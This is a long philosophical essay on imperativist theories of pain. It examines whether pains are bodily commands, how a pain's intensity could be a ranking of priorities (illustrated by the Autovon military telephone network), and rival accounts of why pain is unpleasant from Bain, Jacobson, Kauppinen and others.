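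Coninx doubts that pains as common as headaches and stomach aches can all be mistakes. Pain takes up attention and disrupts behaviour, so each false alarm puts the organism at a serious disadvantage. Klein himself rejects the idea that the pain system works on a "better safe than sorry" principle.

She also argues that these pains often help, though not in the way his schema requires. People with bowel cramps curl up, rub their abdomens or warm them, which can ease the cramps while the bowel muscles stay active. Babies with cramps scream, which brings help. People with migraines lie still in the dark, whereas people with cluster headaches, a different kind of severe headache, tend to become restless. None of this amounts to keeping the bowel from moving or the head from bearing pressure, and the two kinds of headache lead to nearly opposite behaviour. Coninx concludes that no single type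 of protective action fits all pains.

Martínez's command to end the disturbance fits these cases much better, since it allows for warmth, darkness or a trip to the doctor. But a command that general gives little guidance. Coninx points out that someone who has to work out that a painkiller would help is deliberating, and action without deliberation was one of the main things imperative theories were meant to explain. Imperativists therefore have to choose between a specific command like "Keep the ankle from bearing weight!", which can guide action immediately but fits only some pains, and a general one, which fits nearly all pains but leaves people to work out what to do.

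Coninx also objects that the same commands seem to fit experiences that are not pains. A woman who touches a nettle feels a sting and pulls her hand away. If she sees a spider on her hand in a country with dangerous spiders, she feels fear and pulls her hand away just as fast. Both responses protect the hand. Similarly, someone with sunburnt arms and someone disgusted by a filthy toilet will both try to keep their skin from touching anything. Klein accepts that some emotions are commands. If the sting and the fear have the same command as their whole content, they should feel the same, but they obviously don't.

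He could say that the command in fear is to get away from the spider, not to protect the hand. Coninx replies that the sting could equally be a command to get away from the nettle, so the biology gives no reason to describe the two cases differently. This is a serious problem for pure imperativism, but less so for Hall, who can say that the sting also describes the condition of the hand.

Coninx aims both charges at the argument from pain's biological function, and she grants that they don't affect arguments from how pain feels. But Klein uses biological function to determine a pain's content, so he can't easily do without it. It may also be a mistake to look for one content that all pains share. De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025), in *Expanding Evaluativism*, note that pain doesn't seem to have a single function, and they cite the philosopher Jennifer Corns, who argues that pain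 is not a natural kind. If she is right, the pain of a sprained ankle might be a command to protect the ankle even though a headache is something else.

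## Whether a pain's intensity is a ranking of priorities

A sprained ankle may ache faintly or hurt so much that the person can think of nothing else. If how a pain feels depends on what it commands, the faint ache and the severe pain must command different things. But both seem to command the person to keep weight off the ankle. Klein's schema marks the difference with the letter P, but he still has to explain how one command can be stronger than another.

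### The objection from degrees

The philosopher Adam Pautz granted in 2010 that commands come in degrees, but he could not see how those degrees would correspond to degrees of pain. In a passage that Klein and Martínez quote, he imagines someone who has two pains in a row, the second about twice as bad as the first. He asks what in the content of the two commands could account for that difference.

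Philosophers who think that pain represents the state of the body can explain a pain's intensity more easily, because many things in the world come in larger and smaller amounts. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye proposed in 2011 that a pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person "to degree x", so a pain hurts more when the disturbance seems worse. Martínez discusses this formula in the blog post *Tye's new take on pain*.

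Pautz raised a problem with this answer too, in the comments on that post. Suppose a small cut, of a kind that usually does little harm, lets in dangerous bacteria. The cut is now very bad for the person, but it hurts no more than other small cuts. The degree of pain seems to correspond to the kind of cut, not to how bad the particular cut is.

Cutter and Tye objected to imperativism. They compared "(Please) stop that bodily disturbance" with "Stop that bodily disturbance!!!" and took mild and severe pains to differ in the same way. On this view, what a pain is like depends on both its content and its urgency, whereas intentionalists hold that it depends on content alone.

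Klein and Martínez agree that the two sentences may have the same content, but think they differ in politeness, not intensity. Someone can demand, request or politely suggest the same thing. A rude tone often shows that a command is intense, but tone and intensity are distinct. Similarly, a man may convey how hot a 110-degree day is by swearing, but his claim about the temperature depends on what he says.

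This reply shows only that intensity could be part of a command's content. Klein and Martínez could have stipulated that it is, by attaching a number to each command, but they thought that would look ad hoc. They wanted intensity to follow from an account of commands in general.

### A command as a ranking of outcomes

Klein and Martínez start from the idea of a possible world, a complete way things could be. As a first approximation, the content of "Pass the salt!" is the set of worlds in which you pass the salt. They call these the satisfaction worlds.

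They use the command "Raise money for Oxfam!" to show that a command's content can't just be its set of satisfaction worlds. The speaker may mean that any amount will do, or that the more you raise, the better. On either reading, you satisfy the command in the same worlds, namely those in which you raise some money. But if you raise £10 when you could easily have raised £500, you have done all the speaker asks on the first reading and less than the speaker encourages on the second.

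So Klein and Martínez add a ranking of worlds to the content, which they write as an ordered pair:

⟨W, ≳⟩

W is the set of satisfaction worlds, and "a ≳ b" means that world a ranks at least as high as world b. If raising any amount will do, the ranking has only two levels, with the satisfaction worlds above all others. If more is better, the satisfaction worlds are also ranked among themselves, so a world in which you raise £500 ranks above one in which you raise £10.

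A command's ranking covers all possible worlds, including those in which people obey other commands. It doesn't have to put every world in which the command is satisfied above every world in which it isn't. A command can therefore include a ranking on which it is sometimes better to disobey it and obey a different command.

### Three calls and one line

Klein and Martínez give the example of Autovon, a telephone network that the US military built during the Cold War to keep communications going through a nuclear attack. The keypad had four extra keys that callers could use to raise a call's priority above the ordinary level, Routine. When the lines were full, a higher-priority call cut off a lower-priority one.

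Suppose that two bases have one working line between them. A clerk is using it for a Routine call about blankets when a colonel places an Immediate call, which ranks higher. The exchange disconnects the clerk, who hears a special tone, and connects the colonel. A minute later, a radar officer places a Flash call, which ranks higher still, and the exchange disconnects the colonel.

The colonel's call amounted to a command to connect him, with a ranking that put the radar officer first in line for the connection, the colonel second and the clerk third. So by the colonel's own command, it was better for his call to fail and let a Flash call through than for it to succeed and block one.

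The highest level, Flash Override, had no such exceptions. *Defense Switched Network*, a training manual for the network that replaced Autovon, explains that a Flash Override call could cut off any other call and that no call could cut it off. Flash Override resembles the reset in Microchip's scheme, which outranks even the non-maskable interrupt.

Klein and Martínez use this to define intensity. One command wins over another if someone obeys only the first, or obeys it sooner. In the simplest case, a command is more intense than another if the rankings in both commands put its winning above the other's. Both rankings put the Flash call above the Immediate call, so the Flash call is more intense. The Immediate call is more intense than the Routine call for the same reason.

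### Intensity and priority

What happened to a call depended on the other traffic as well as its level. An exchange tried alternative routes before it cut anyone off, so on a quiet night a Routine call went straight through. A Flash call failed if other Flash calls already filled every line.

Klein and Martínez draw a similar distinction between a command's intensity, which belongs to the command, and its priority, which depends on what else is going on. Urgent dusting becomes less urgent when the house is on fire, and an ache in the toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears. More intense commands usually, but not always, have higher priority. Klein had earlier treated intensity and priority as the same thing, which is why his schema confusingly uses "priority" for P, a ranking function that captures intensity.

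In practice, a change of circumstances may alter the pain as well as its priority. Fear of the bear might make the toe hurt less, since fear can weaken damage signals. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 healthy volunteers moderate pain in two situations. The volunteers rated the pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain, but felt bad about it when it was the worst that could happen.

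The result is awkward for Martínez, who uses the command to explain a pain's unpleasantness. If the same command came with the same ranking in both situations, the pain should have been equally unpleasant in both. He could say that the nervous system issued a weaker command when something worse was possible, or that the volunteers were rating their relief along with the pain. The result is less awkward for Klein, because he uses the command to explain the pain itself.

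### Two pains and a train

To see how the rankings work for pain, suppose that the woman with the sprained ankle also grazed her palm when she fell. One pain commands her to keep weight off the ankle, and the other commands her to keep the palm from touching anything. She still wants to catch her train, and there is a rough stick beside the wall.

| What she does | Ankle protected | Palm protected | Train caught |
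|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the wall | yes | yes | no |
| Leans on the stick | yes | no | yes |
| Limps without the stick | no | yes | yes |

The two commands conflict when she chooses between leaning on the stick, which presses on the raw skin of her palm, and limping, which puts weight on her ankle. If both commands rank leaning on the stick above limping, the ankle hurts more. The palm's command then resembles the colonel's call, since it itself ranks pressing on the raw skin above putting weight on the ankle.

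Now suppose that the ankle's ranking puts missing the train above limping, while the palm's puts catching the train with a sore hand above staying on the wall. She can use the stick to reach the station, which protects her ankle but hurts her palm, the less intense of the two pains. If someone removes the stick, she has to either stay on the wall and miss the train or limp to the station. The ankle's ranking favours staying, but she may limp anyway because her daughter is waiting at the station, in which case the ankle pain loses priority without becoming less intense.

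Comparing two pains in the same place is harder. A week later, the ankle still aches, but less. Both pains command her to keep weight off the ankle, so she can't obey one at the expense of the other. Klein and Martínez discuss a similar case in which a prophet and a pastor both say, "Repent of your sins, and the sooner the better!" The prophet means it more intensely, though the two commands have the same satisfaction worlds. The difference appears when a third demand competes with repentance, such as moving your car out of a fire lane. The prophet's command ranks immediate repentance above moving the car, but the pastor's may not.

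The full definition therefore compares two commands by how each ranks against a third. One command is more intense than another if it does better in at least one such comparison and worse in none. In the ankle example, the third command could be to catch a train. On the day of the fall, protecting the ankle came above catching the train in the pain's ranking, and a week later it came below. The earlier pain was more intense, provided that no other comparison favours the later one.

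Knowing how intense each sensation is may not be enough to decide what to do. Klein and Martínez imagine a hiker deciding whether to stop, whose foot pain is more intense than her hunger or thirst. They suggest giving each sensation's ranking a weight and finding the overall ranking that disagrees with them least. Suppose that the pain ranks stopping first, while hunger and thirst each rank walking on to an inn first. If all three have a weight of 1, walking on conflicts with a total weight of 1 and stopping conflicts with 2, so she walks on. If the pain has a weight of 3, walking on conflicts with 3 and stopping still conflicts with 2, so she stops. The weights could also help explain why some people put up with intense pain more readily than others.

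### How a ranking could make one pain twice as bad

Ranking pains from mildest to worst does not alone determine whether one is twice as bad as another. Runners who finish first and second may be a second or an hour apart. But people readily judge one pain to be twice as bad as another. In the same comments, Pautz cited experiments by the pain researcher Donald Price that used a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how much something hurts. Price concluded that these ratings can be meaningfully compared as ratios. Pautz asked why ratios should make sense for loudness but not for pain.

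Klein and Martínez answer that a ranking can produce ratios if it is fine-grained enough. Suppose the palm's ranking places protecting the palm level with keeping £20, above keeping any smaller sum and below keeping any larger one. If the ankle's ranking places protecting the ankle level with keeping £40, the ankle's pain is twice as intense. The ratio comes entirely from which options are ranked equally, so nothing in the body has to double.

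They also mention comparing pains through gambles, which removes the need for money. Suppose the palm's pain has badness h, the ankle's pain has badness H, and no pain has badness zero. One option is to have the palm's pain for certain. The other is a gamble with probability p of the ankle's pain and otherwise no pain. If the two options rank equally, then h = pH, so H/h = 1/p. For example, if they rank equally when p is one half, the ankle's pain is twice as bad. This works only if the rankings of gambles meet the consistency conditions that decision theorists have set out.

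People do make trade-offs of this kind. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, participants bid money to reduce pain, offering an average of 8.06 monetary units for themselves, 9.30 for a partner and 9.53 for a stranger. They could put a price on a stranger's pain without receiving a command from it, so the price someone puts on her own pain may also reflect her views about money and pain rather than a ranking within the pain.

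Klein and Martínez leave open whether pain really has ratios. They point out that experimenters who ask for ratios will get them, and that the type of curve researchers use to model the answers can fit almost any steadily rising set of numbers. They also argue, in what they admit is a very speculative argument, that a scale with true ratios needs a zero, but a pain of zero intensity is hard to imagine because it would be no pain at all. Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, treats zero as the point before an experience begins, which seems a natural answer.

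Klein argues in the comments that a ranking may be all the body needs. Someone who is hungry and thirsty has to know which problem to deal with first, and gains nothing by knowing that she is twice as hungry as thirsty. That may be true when she is choosing between two things, but when someone has to weigh one large demand against several small ones, as the hiker does, it would help to know how much larger the large one is.

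### Commands with no common ranking

Some commands can't be ranked against each other by intensity. Suppose a friend tells you to raise money for Oxfam and the head of your department tells you to repaint your office. Each command may come with a ranking that puts that command first, in which case neither is more intense. Klein and Martínez add that two commands may also be incomparable because each ranks higher against a different third demand. You can still decide which to obey first, because priority also depends on your plans and on who gave the commands.

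They think pain and hunger are only partly comparable. A person can judge that she is hungrier than she is sore, but they doubt that she can judge herself twice as hungry as she is sore. They suggest this is because the rankings are detailed enough to give ratios between two pains or between two hungers, but not between a pain and a hunger. Morales, by contrast, holds that all conscious experiences share a single magnitude of felt intensity. If so, ratios between pain and hunger should make sense, and experimenters could test whether people judge them consistently.

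Klein and Martínez hold that any two pains can be compared in intensity. The command in each pain must therefore come with a ranking that puts every more intense pain above it, including pains the person has never had. They answer the worry that such a ranking is too elaborate by saying that patterns of nerve firing could approximate it.

Pain may work more simply, as Autovon did. A caller who pressed a priority key sent one extra digit, which outranked others only because engineers had built the exchanges to treat it that way. If a pain signal is similar, its intensity depends on how the rest of the brain responds to it. Klein and Martínez concede that this would leave them with only a "quasi-intentionalism", in which pains are commands but their intensity is not part of their content. They could avoid the concession by using Millikan's theory, on which a signal's content depends partly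 on what its receivers have the function of doing with it. The response of the rest of the brain would then help determine the pain's content.

### A network that ranks and feels nothing

The Autovon telephone network ranked calls and interrupted lower-priority ones, but it presumably felt no pain, so a ranked command isn't enough for felt pain. This doesn't refute Klein and Martínez's account of what makes one pain more intense than another, because they use the network to explain how a command can contain a ranking, not as a model of a mind.

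An imperativist could reply that Autovon's commands were about telephone lines, whereas a pain commands someone to protect a body. But an engineer could replace the calls with signals from a crane, each a command to keep weight off some part of the crane, and let the signals interrupt one another. The crane would then have commands to protect its own body, yet few people would conclude that it was in pain.

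A second reply is that intentionalism concerns only what conscious states are like, so it doesn't imply that everything with content is conscious. But Klein also made a stronger claim in a 2007 paper, quoted by Coninx, where he reduced the difference between being in pain and being free of it to "just the presence or absence of an imperative". If he meant that to explain why anything is felt at all, Autovon would be a counterexample.

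Imperativists can also say that content must meet a further condition to be conscious. Martínez ties his 2010 account to Tye's PANIC theory, on which the content of an experience must be "poised", or ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. Autovon had no beliefs or desires, so nothing in it was poised. This answers the objection, but it means that being poised explains why a pain is felt, and the ranking explains only how strong the pain is.

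Klein could give two further answers. In a passage Coninx quotes, he argues that a sensation makes little sense when an organism can do nothing about the state that causes it. On this view, pain is conscious because people can choose how to respond. But an Autovon exchange also had some choice, since it could try other routes before cutting off a call. Klein would therefore have to explain what kind of choice requires feeling. He also holds that people obey the body's commands because they care about their bodies, which telephone exchanges can't do. But he thinks people with asymbolia have lost this care and still feel pain, so care can't be what makes a pain felt.

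The most defensible position for an imperativist is therefore that the ranking explains how strong a pain is, and something else explains why it is felt. Cochrane, in *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, gives feeling a larger role, arguing that in creatures like us, pleasant and unpleasant feelings largely settle which motivation prevails. On that view, the woman on the wall ranks her ankle above the train partly because of what she feels, rather than feeling it as a result of the ranking.

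### Intensity as a demand on attention

Two philosophers have recently explained a pain's intensity in terms of attention rather than the content of a command. Burgess (2026), in *Pains You Can't Ignore*, defines intensity as the degree to which a pain demands involuntary attention. He relies on the global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. He takes intensity to be a feature of how a pain is represented, not of what is represented, much as a newspaper can print the same story on the front page or page ten.

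Burgess in effect accepts that intensity is something over and above content, which Cutter and Tye presented as an objection. His account gives up the strict intentionalism that Klein and Martínez wanted to preserve, but it makes intensity independent of the dispute over what pain represents. Burgess says the main theories of pain's badness can share his account. An imperativist, for example, could say that a mild and a severe pain carry the same command, but the severe one is more insistent.

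In *Pain Intensities*, Soland (2026) separates two magnitudes that other accounts often combine. Affective intensity is how unpleasant a pain is, and sensory intensity is how strong it feels apart from that unpleasantness. Soland cites a 2013 study in which hypnotic suggestion changed the affective intensity without changing the sensory intensity.

Soland argues that sensory intensity doesn't represent the strength of the stimulus, such as how hot something is. Heat usually begins to hurt at about 108°F (42°C). Something at 106°F feels only a little hotter than something at 104°F. If pain represented temperature in the same way, 108°F should feel only a little more intense than 106°F, but the intensity rises sharply when the heat starts to hurt.

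On Soland's account, sensory intensity reflects salience, which is how much attentional processing the brain gives its representation of a noxious stimulus. Soland's earlier paper *Does Loudness Represent Sound Intensity?* (2022) explains loudness by attention in a similar way. The sharp rise at 108°F would then occur because painful heat takes up much more attention than warmth. Soland also cites brain imaging of the "pain matrix", a network of brain areas that researchers once thought was specific to pain. Harmless stimuli activate the same areas, and some researchers now think the network responds to whatever is salient.

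Imperativists can also explain the abrupt rise in intensity. In reply to another of Pautz's objections, Klein and Martínez accept that the type of content changes when warmth becomes painful. Below the threshold, the sensation describes a temperature, and above it the sensation commands someone to do something about the heat. They think the change makes sense because the heat has become threatening. If a command begins at the threshold, intensity should rise abruptly there. The rise is therefore evidence against the view that pain works like a thermometer, but it doesn't favour salience over commands.

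Soland's best evidence is that distraction weakens pain, as Buhle and Wager found with memory tasks. But other experiments on distraction have had mixed results. A better test could build on the 1996 tone experiment, in which pain disrupted the volunteers' judgements only briefly. If intensity is the amount of attention a pain receives, the pain should have felt weaker once the disruption ended. Experimenters could check this by asking volunteers to rate their pain before and after that point.

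Burgess and Soland seem to disagree about some cases. Suppose a man with toothache becomes absorbed in a film and attends little to the pain, although it keeps pulling strongly at his attention. On Soland's account, the pain's sensory intensity should fall, but on Burgess's it should stay high for as long as the pull remains strong.

The distinction between sensory and affective intensity also creates a problem for the ranking account, which gives each pain only one ranking. Morales describes dental patients who received electrical stimulation of their nerves after taking fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. They reported that the pain was less intense than without the drug but just as unpleasant. If the ranking determines unpleasantness, the ranking stayed the same, and a pure imperativist has to find some other change in the command to explain why the pain felt weaker. If the ranking determines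 sensory intensity, the ranking fell, although the patients presumably wanted the pain to stop as much as before. A hybrid theorist can say that the drug changed the pain's descriptive content but not its command.

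## Whether a command can explain why pain is unpleasant

The dental patients who took fentanyl had a weaker pain that was just as unpleasant, so a theory of how strong a pain is may not explain why it is unpleasant. *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (Bain, 2012) gives the example of someone who steps into a bath that is too hot. An explanation of why her pain is unpleasant has to account for its being bad for her and giving her a reason to lift her foot out.

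A reason for doing something can be a motive or a justification, and you can have either without the other. If the train at the platform is going where you need to go but you don't believe it, you have a good reason to board but no motive. If you wrongly think it is going there, you have a motive but no good reason. Bain holds that an unpleasant pain supplies both. The bather's pain makes sense of her lifting her foot and is also a good reason to lift it, though something more important could outweigh that reason.

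### Whether an order gives a reason to obey

Bain argues that commands can't supply either kind of reason:

1. An unpleasant pain gives a person a good reason to act and makes sense of her acting.
2. Receiving an order does neither by itself.
3. So the unpleasantness of a pain does not consist in receiving an order.

To support the second premise, Bain borrows an example from Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to switch on any radio he believes to be off. Someone who knows this can predict what he will do with the next radio, but can't see what point he finds in it. Learning that he expects to enjoy it would help. Bain thinks imperativism similarly explains why the bather was inclined to lift her foot, but not why lifting it seemed worth doing.

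Imperativists can't reply that the order is like a shout that hurts the ears, because that would use unpleasantness to explain unpleasantness. A better reply is that people who obey their pains usually avoid injury. Bain answers by imagining a woman whose brain an evil genius has rewired so that injuries never hurt her but a lover's gentle touch is agonising. She knows about the rewiring, so she knows that obeying the pain won't protect her from anything, but she still has an excellent reason to stop the caresses.

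Martínez thinks a pain can be an order and a piece of advice at once. When Celia's father orders her to bed, he is in charge of her bedtime, but he is also right that she will be tired at school if she stays up. Martínez calls such orders "benevolent-dictator imperatives". Pains are usually good advice because they evolved to get rid of bodily damage. The pain of the agonising caresses is then bad advice, because the woman has no reason to protect her skin. Martínez therefore has to find her reason for stopping the caresses in the pain's bad effects on her.

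Klein's explanation relies on people accepting their bodies' authority. According to *Imperativism*, this acceptance makes people respond even to commands they know are silly, so Klein can explain why the rewired woman pulls away. But a loyal subject may also treat a mad king's decrees as reasons, and that doesn't make them good reasons. Klein's account therefore explains why the woman treats her pain as a reason better than it explains why the pain is a reason.

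### Pain as a perception of something bad

Bain prefers evaluativism, the view that a pain represents a disturbance in some part of the body and is unpleasant because it also represents that disturbance as bad for the person. "Bad" here means roughly that the disturbance is apt to stop the body working properly, though some evaluativists add that the person must care about this. Evaluativism seems better able to explain how pain gives people reasons to act. If you learn that having radios on seems good to the man, you begin to understand his behavior, even if you don't share his view. Similarly, the bather lifts her foot because its condition seems bad to her.

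Many philosophers, following David Hume, doubt that a representation of how things are can motivate anyone by itself. Believing that there is beer in the fridge motivates a man to go to the kitchen only if he wants a beer. Bain replies that a well-known argument for this view, by Michael Smith, applies to beliefs but not to perceptions. Smith points out that a belief tends to disappear when a perception contradicts it, and argues that a state that functions as a desire would not. But a perception doesn't disappear when another perception contradicts it either. A straight stick half in water still looks bent to someone who can feel that it is straight. Smith's argument therefore doesn't rule out perceptions that motivate, but showing that there are any requires a further argument. Bain mostly relies on how natural it seems that someone struck by the badness of her own injury will be moved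 to do something about it.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, raises a more basic doubt. Evaluativists usually say that pains represent badness without using concepts, since babies and animals presumably lack the concept of badness. Kauppinen asks what would make a pain represent badness in this way. It isn't enough that the pain occurs when something bad is happening, because an experience could do that without its object seeming bad at all.

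Mitchell (2024), in *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, accepts that unpleasant pains represent an injury as bad but denies that this evaluative content is enough to make them unpleasant. He compares feeling a doctor prick your toe with seeing the prick but feeling nothing, as may happen after a spinal injury. Both experiences are about the toe, so the difference must lie partly in how you are aware of it. Mitchell therefore adds to evaluativism a distinctive, affective way of feeling your own body.

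### Killing the messenger

Plutarch wrote that Tigranes cut off the head of the first messenger to tell him that his enemy Lucullus was approaching. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, recalls the story because critics think that theories like his make taking a painkiller equally foolish. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The unpleasantness of a pain consists in a message about the body.
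2. Receiving a message about the body is not bad in itself.
3. So nobody has a reason to take a painkiller simply to be rid of the unpleasantness.

The conclusion is plainly false, so at least one premise must be false too. *Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain 2017) describes how critics use the argument against evaluativism. A woman who learns that she is seriously ill is worse off because of the illness, and perhaps because the news frightens her, but believing that she is ill doesn't itself seem to make her worse off. Critics ask why it should be any worse to have an experience that represents her body as being in a bad state.

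Bain himself had used this argument against imperativism. If the bather can't get her foot out of the water, she has good reason to take a painkiller. But she would be stopping the command, not obeying it, and merely being told to do something doesn't seem bad enough to justify taking a pill.

Martínez answers that a pain can be like spam. He imagines a student, Iris, who has toothache late at night and a dentist's appointment in the morning. She can do nothing more about the tooth, but the command still dominates her priorities and keeps her from studying or sleeping. It makes sense to silence it, even if pain isn't bad in itself. Hospital staff switch off warning systems that produce too many alerts, and smokers cover up the health warnings on cigarette packets. Martínez also counts as spam the pain of surgery, pain from damaged nerves, and pain from harmless caresses. He accepts that,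 on his view, people have no justification for silencing a pain whose command is good advice and has the right urgency.

Bain objects that this leaves out something bad about even the briefest pain. He imagines Stan, at the end of a happy life, calmly walking barefoot on a beach and waiting for the sun to set. In one version, Stan steps on a sharp stone, which hurts intensely for a moment but does no damage, and the distraction makes him miss the last of the sunset. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses it too. Neither event upsets him. Bain thinks the first version is slightly worse for Stan, even though Stan loses no more from the interruption.

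The example is persuasive because the interference is the same in both versions. Martínez could deny that the first version is worse, but most people would surely choose the rustle. Similarly, as Bain says, a victim of brief torture who cries "I can't stand this" is not complaining about the order of her goals. The comparison with spam explains why people silence many lasting pains, and it fits how the psychologists describe chronic pain, as chronic interruption. But it doesn't explain why a momentary pain is worse than a noise that interrupts just as much.

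### A desire that seems frustrated

In *Not Only a Messenger*, Jacobson (2019) rejects the argument's first premise. In her attitudinal-representational theory, a pain represents a condition of the body, but its painfulness consists in an attitude towards that condition, something like a desire that it not exist. The desire must be frustrated, or at least seem so to the person. The bather's pain represents the damage to her foot, and she wants the damage not to be there. A pain is therefore more than a message, and a frustrated desire seems more likely than a message to be bad in itself.

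The frustration has to be subjective because pain can be unpleasant even when nothing is wrong with the body. If a nerve disorder makes a healthy foot hurt, the desire for an undamaged foot is in fact satisfied, but the pain is no less unpleasant.

Bain doubts that the apparent frustration of a desire is always bad. He imagines Linda, who has a strong and peculiar desire not to be facing lines of unequal length. She is looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, though she knows they are equal. Her desire appears to be frustrated because the lines look unequal to her, but her situation need not be bad for her at all.

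Jacobson could require that Linda also experience the inequality as unwanted. Bain agrees that this would help. But in the case of pain, this would mean that the experience represents damage as unwanted, which Bain considers a way of representing it as bad. Jacobson's theory would then be a form of evaluativism that explains badness in terms of desire, so the two theories may be closer than their dispute suggests.

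### Whether perceiving harm is itself bad

Bain rejects the second premise instead. In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?*, he compares pain with grief and fear. Grief is a kind of suffering in which a death strikes someone as terrible for her. Someone who fears a spider suffers too, even if she knows it is harmless. Bain later explained how pain differs from merely believing bad news. A person in pain seems to encounter the harm to her body directly, whereas a person who hears a diagnosis is only told about it.

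He also offers a short argument in *Why Take Painkillers?*:

1. The unpleasantness of a pain is bad in itself.
2. That unpleasantness consists in perceiving damage to one's body as bad for one.
3. So perceiving damage to one's body as bad for one is bad in itself.

The argument is valid, but anyone with a theory of unpleasantness can put that theory into the second premise. Kauppinen does this with commands, in reply to what he calls the "Shooting the Officer" objection. The argument can therefore be used to defend both kinds of theory, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

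Bain concedes that he hasn't explained what is bad about perceiving harm to one's body, but he thinks explanations of value have to stop somewhere. Another puzzle is why perceiving an injury as bad should feel different from judging it to be bad. Bain replies that everyone who explains feelings by their content faces a similar puzzle, so evaluativists have no special duty to solve it. This reply is fair, but a robot could register that one of its joints was in a bad state, and we couldn't tell from evaluative content alone whether the robot would feel anything.

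### "Less of me!"

In 2019, Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward proposed that an unpleasant experience contains a command about itself. In their theory, reflexive imperativism, the command is "Less of U!", where U is the experience that contains it. Pleasant experiences contain the opposite command, for more of themselves. On this view, someone who takes a painkiller is obeying the command, not merely stopping it.

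Klein also directs a command at the pain, in addition to a command to protect the body. The command to protect the body accounts for the pain, and the other, which Kauppinen expresses as "Don't have that sensation!", accounts for its unpleasantness. He reports that Barlassina and Hayward found this implausible, because an order to get rid of a neutral sensation would not make the sensation unpleasant, and the order doesn't seem unpleasant either. They avoid the difficulty by making the command part of the unpleasant experience.

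Martínez presents Barlassina and Hayward's case as resting mainly on introspection. People in pain want first of all to be rid of the pain, simply because it is unpleasant. Barlassina and Hayward also object that, if pains were like spam, Iris would reach for a painkiller only after realising that she could do nothing more for her tooth, but people often try to get rid of a pain at once.

Martínez replies that a fast reaction doesn't show what an experience commands. People with a phobia of spiders spend less time than others looking at pictures of spiders, but he knows of no psychologist who concludes that seeing a spider is a command to stop seeing it. But Barlassina and Hayward could say that these people look away to reduce their fear, and that the fear contains the kind of command they propose. Martínez has better evidence from research that distinguishes patients who treat pain as a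 temporary nuisance from those who are mainly concerned with avoiding it. The second group tends to be more anxious and to fare worse. So wanting above all to end a pain may not be part of what pain is, though this research provides little evidence about the first second of an injury.

Martínez has two further arguments that the command is about the body. He claims that someone who attends closely to a headache finds only a demand to do something about her head, but Barlassina and Hayward can report a different result. His second argument is evolutionary. Marvin Minsky invented, and Claude Shannon built, a machine whose only function was to switch itself off when someone switched it on. A pain whose only function was to end itself would be similarly useless. Ending a pain helps an animal survive when the animal ends it by protecting the body, so on Millikan's theory of content, the command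 is about the body. Martínez grants that another theory of content might give a different answer.

The bath is also a problem for reflexive imperativism. If the pain commanded only its own reduction, an instant painkiller would fully satisfy the command, even while the foot went on scalding. Bain answers a similar claim with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A punch in the stomach might end your desire for an apple, but it wouldn't give you what you wanted. Similarly, a pill can end a pain without achieving what the pain moved the bather to do.

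### Order or shove

Assaf's brute-force objection to Klein is that a pain is more like a push than an order, because a soldier can reason their way out of an order more easily than a runner can reason their way out of the pull of a hurt ankle.

In the comments on *Imperativism*, Klein replies by contrasting the body with other authorities. Most authorities have a limited scope. A soldier, for example, may have to consider whether an order falls within that scope, and an order to commit a war crime presumably does not. Someone who accepted an authority because of an argument can also be argued out of it. The body's authority is harder to lose because it rests on care rather than argument.

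This explains why the runner still limps, but it makes the command less important. A violinist protects her violin because she cares about it, and she needs no command to do so. If care keeps the runner limping, Klein has to say what the command adds. He could answer that the command specifies which body part to protect, what to protect it from, and how urgently.

Someone in pain can choose whether to limp or hop, and can hold still for an injection. A push is therefore not a good comparison either, because it moves a person whatever she decides. Martínez gives pains a nearly fixed weight, which fits these facts better because a weight influences a decision without determining it. But a processor could give a damage signal a fixed weight too, so the difficulty of reasoning a pain away is not evidence that its influence comes from feeling.

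### Relational imperativism

Kauppinen's relational imperativism combines a report, a command and something the person already cares about. On this view, an experience is negative when it presents a state of affairs that bears on one of her concerns and commands her, with authority, to prevent or end such states of affairs. The pain of a sprained ankle presents the ankle as damaged and commands her to protect it. The command has authority because she has a standing concern for her body. This concern can be as simple as a biological drive, so animals can have it too. Fear of a bear presents a different situation and commands her to seek safety. The reports also help with Coninx's case of the nettle and the spider, since the sting and the fear present different things.

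Kauppinen answers Bain's objection about reasons by appealing to projection, the tendency to see our own attitudes as features of things. A private who accepts an order to load his gun comes to see the gun as something to be loaded. Similarly, the bather sees the hot water as something to get out of, which makes sense of her lifting her foot. Kauppinen suggests that seeing the water this way may be what it is to see it as bad without using concepts. Evaluativists would then be right that things seem bad to people in pain, but things would seem bad only because of a command.

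Kauppinen also has a simpler account of intensity than Klein and Martínez, who rank commands against one another. He thinks a command is more forceful the more it requires someone to sacrifice to obey it. Under "Hold the line at any cost!", holding the line and losing every soldier ranks above retreating without loss. Under "Hold the line, but not at the cost of nearly everyone!", retreating without loss ranks higher. An animal could have a command of this kind without being able to represent its other commands.

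Kauppinen needs a second attitude to explain why people take painkillers. A toothache commands the person who has it to get the tooth fixed. She also has a standing concern not to have unpleasant experiences, so she is displeased to be having one, and this displeasure commands her to end the pain. Kauppinen supports the distinction with grief, which makes people want the dead person back rather than a pill that removes the grief. But grief may be a special case, because many mourners feel that they owe it to the dead, and people feel no similar obligation to have a toothache.

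The Linda example is less of a problem for Kauppinen than for Jacobson. The lines she sees bear on something she wants, but Kauppinen can say that seeing them doesn't command her to do anything. He then needs a way to tell which experiences contain commands without first knowing which are unpleasant. Depression is a hard case because it is unpleasant but often seems to take away the urge to act. Kauppinen suggests that it may command people not to engage in further pointless activity, but this command looks chosen to fit the theory.

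### The price of each view

Each position can answer the objections to it, but only by accepting something its opponents find hard to believe.

| Position | What makes a pain unpleasant | What its defenders have to concede |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluativism (Bain) | Perceiving damage as bad for oneself | Some perceptions motivate without a further desire, and nothing more basic explains why having them is bad |
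| Attitudinal-representational theory (Jacobson) | A desire about the body that seems frustrated | Linda's situation is bad for her, or the theory is a form of evaluativism |
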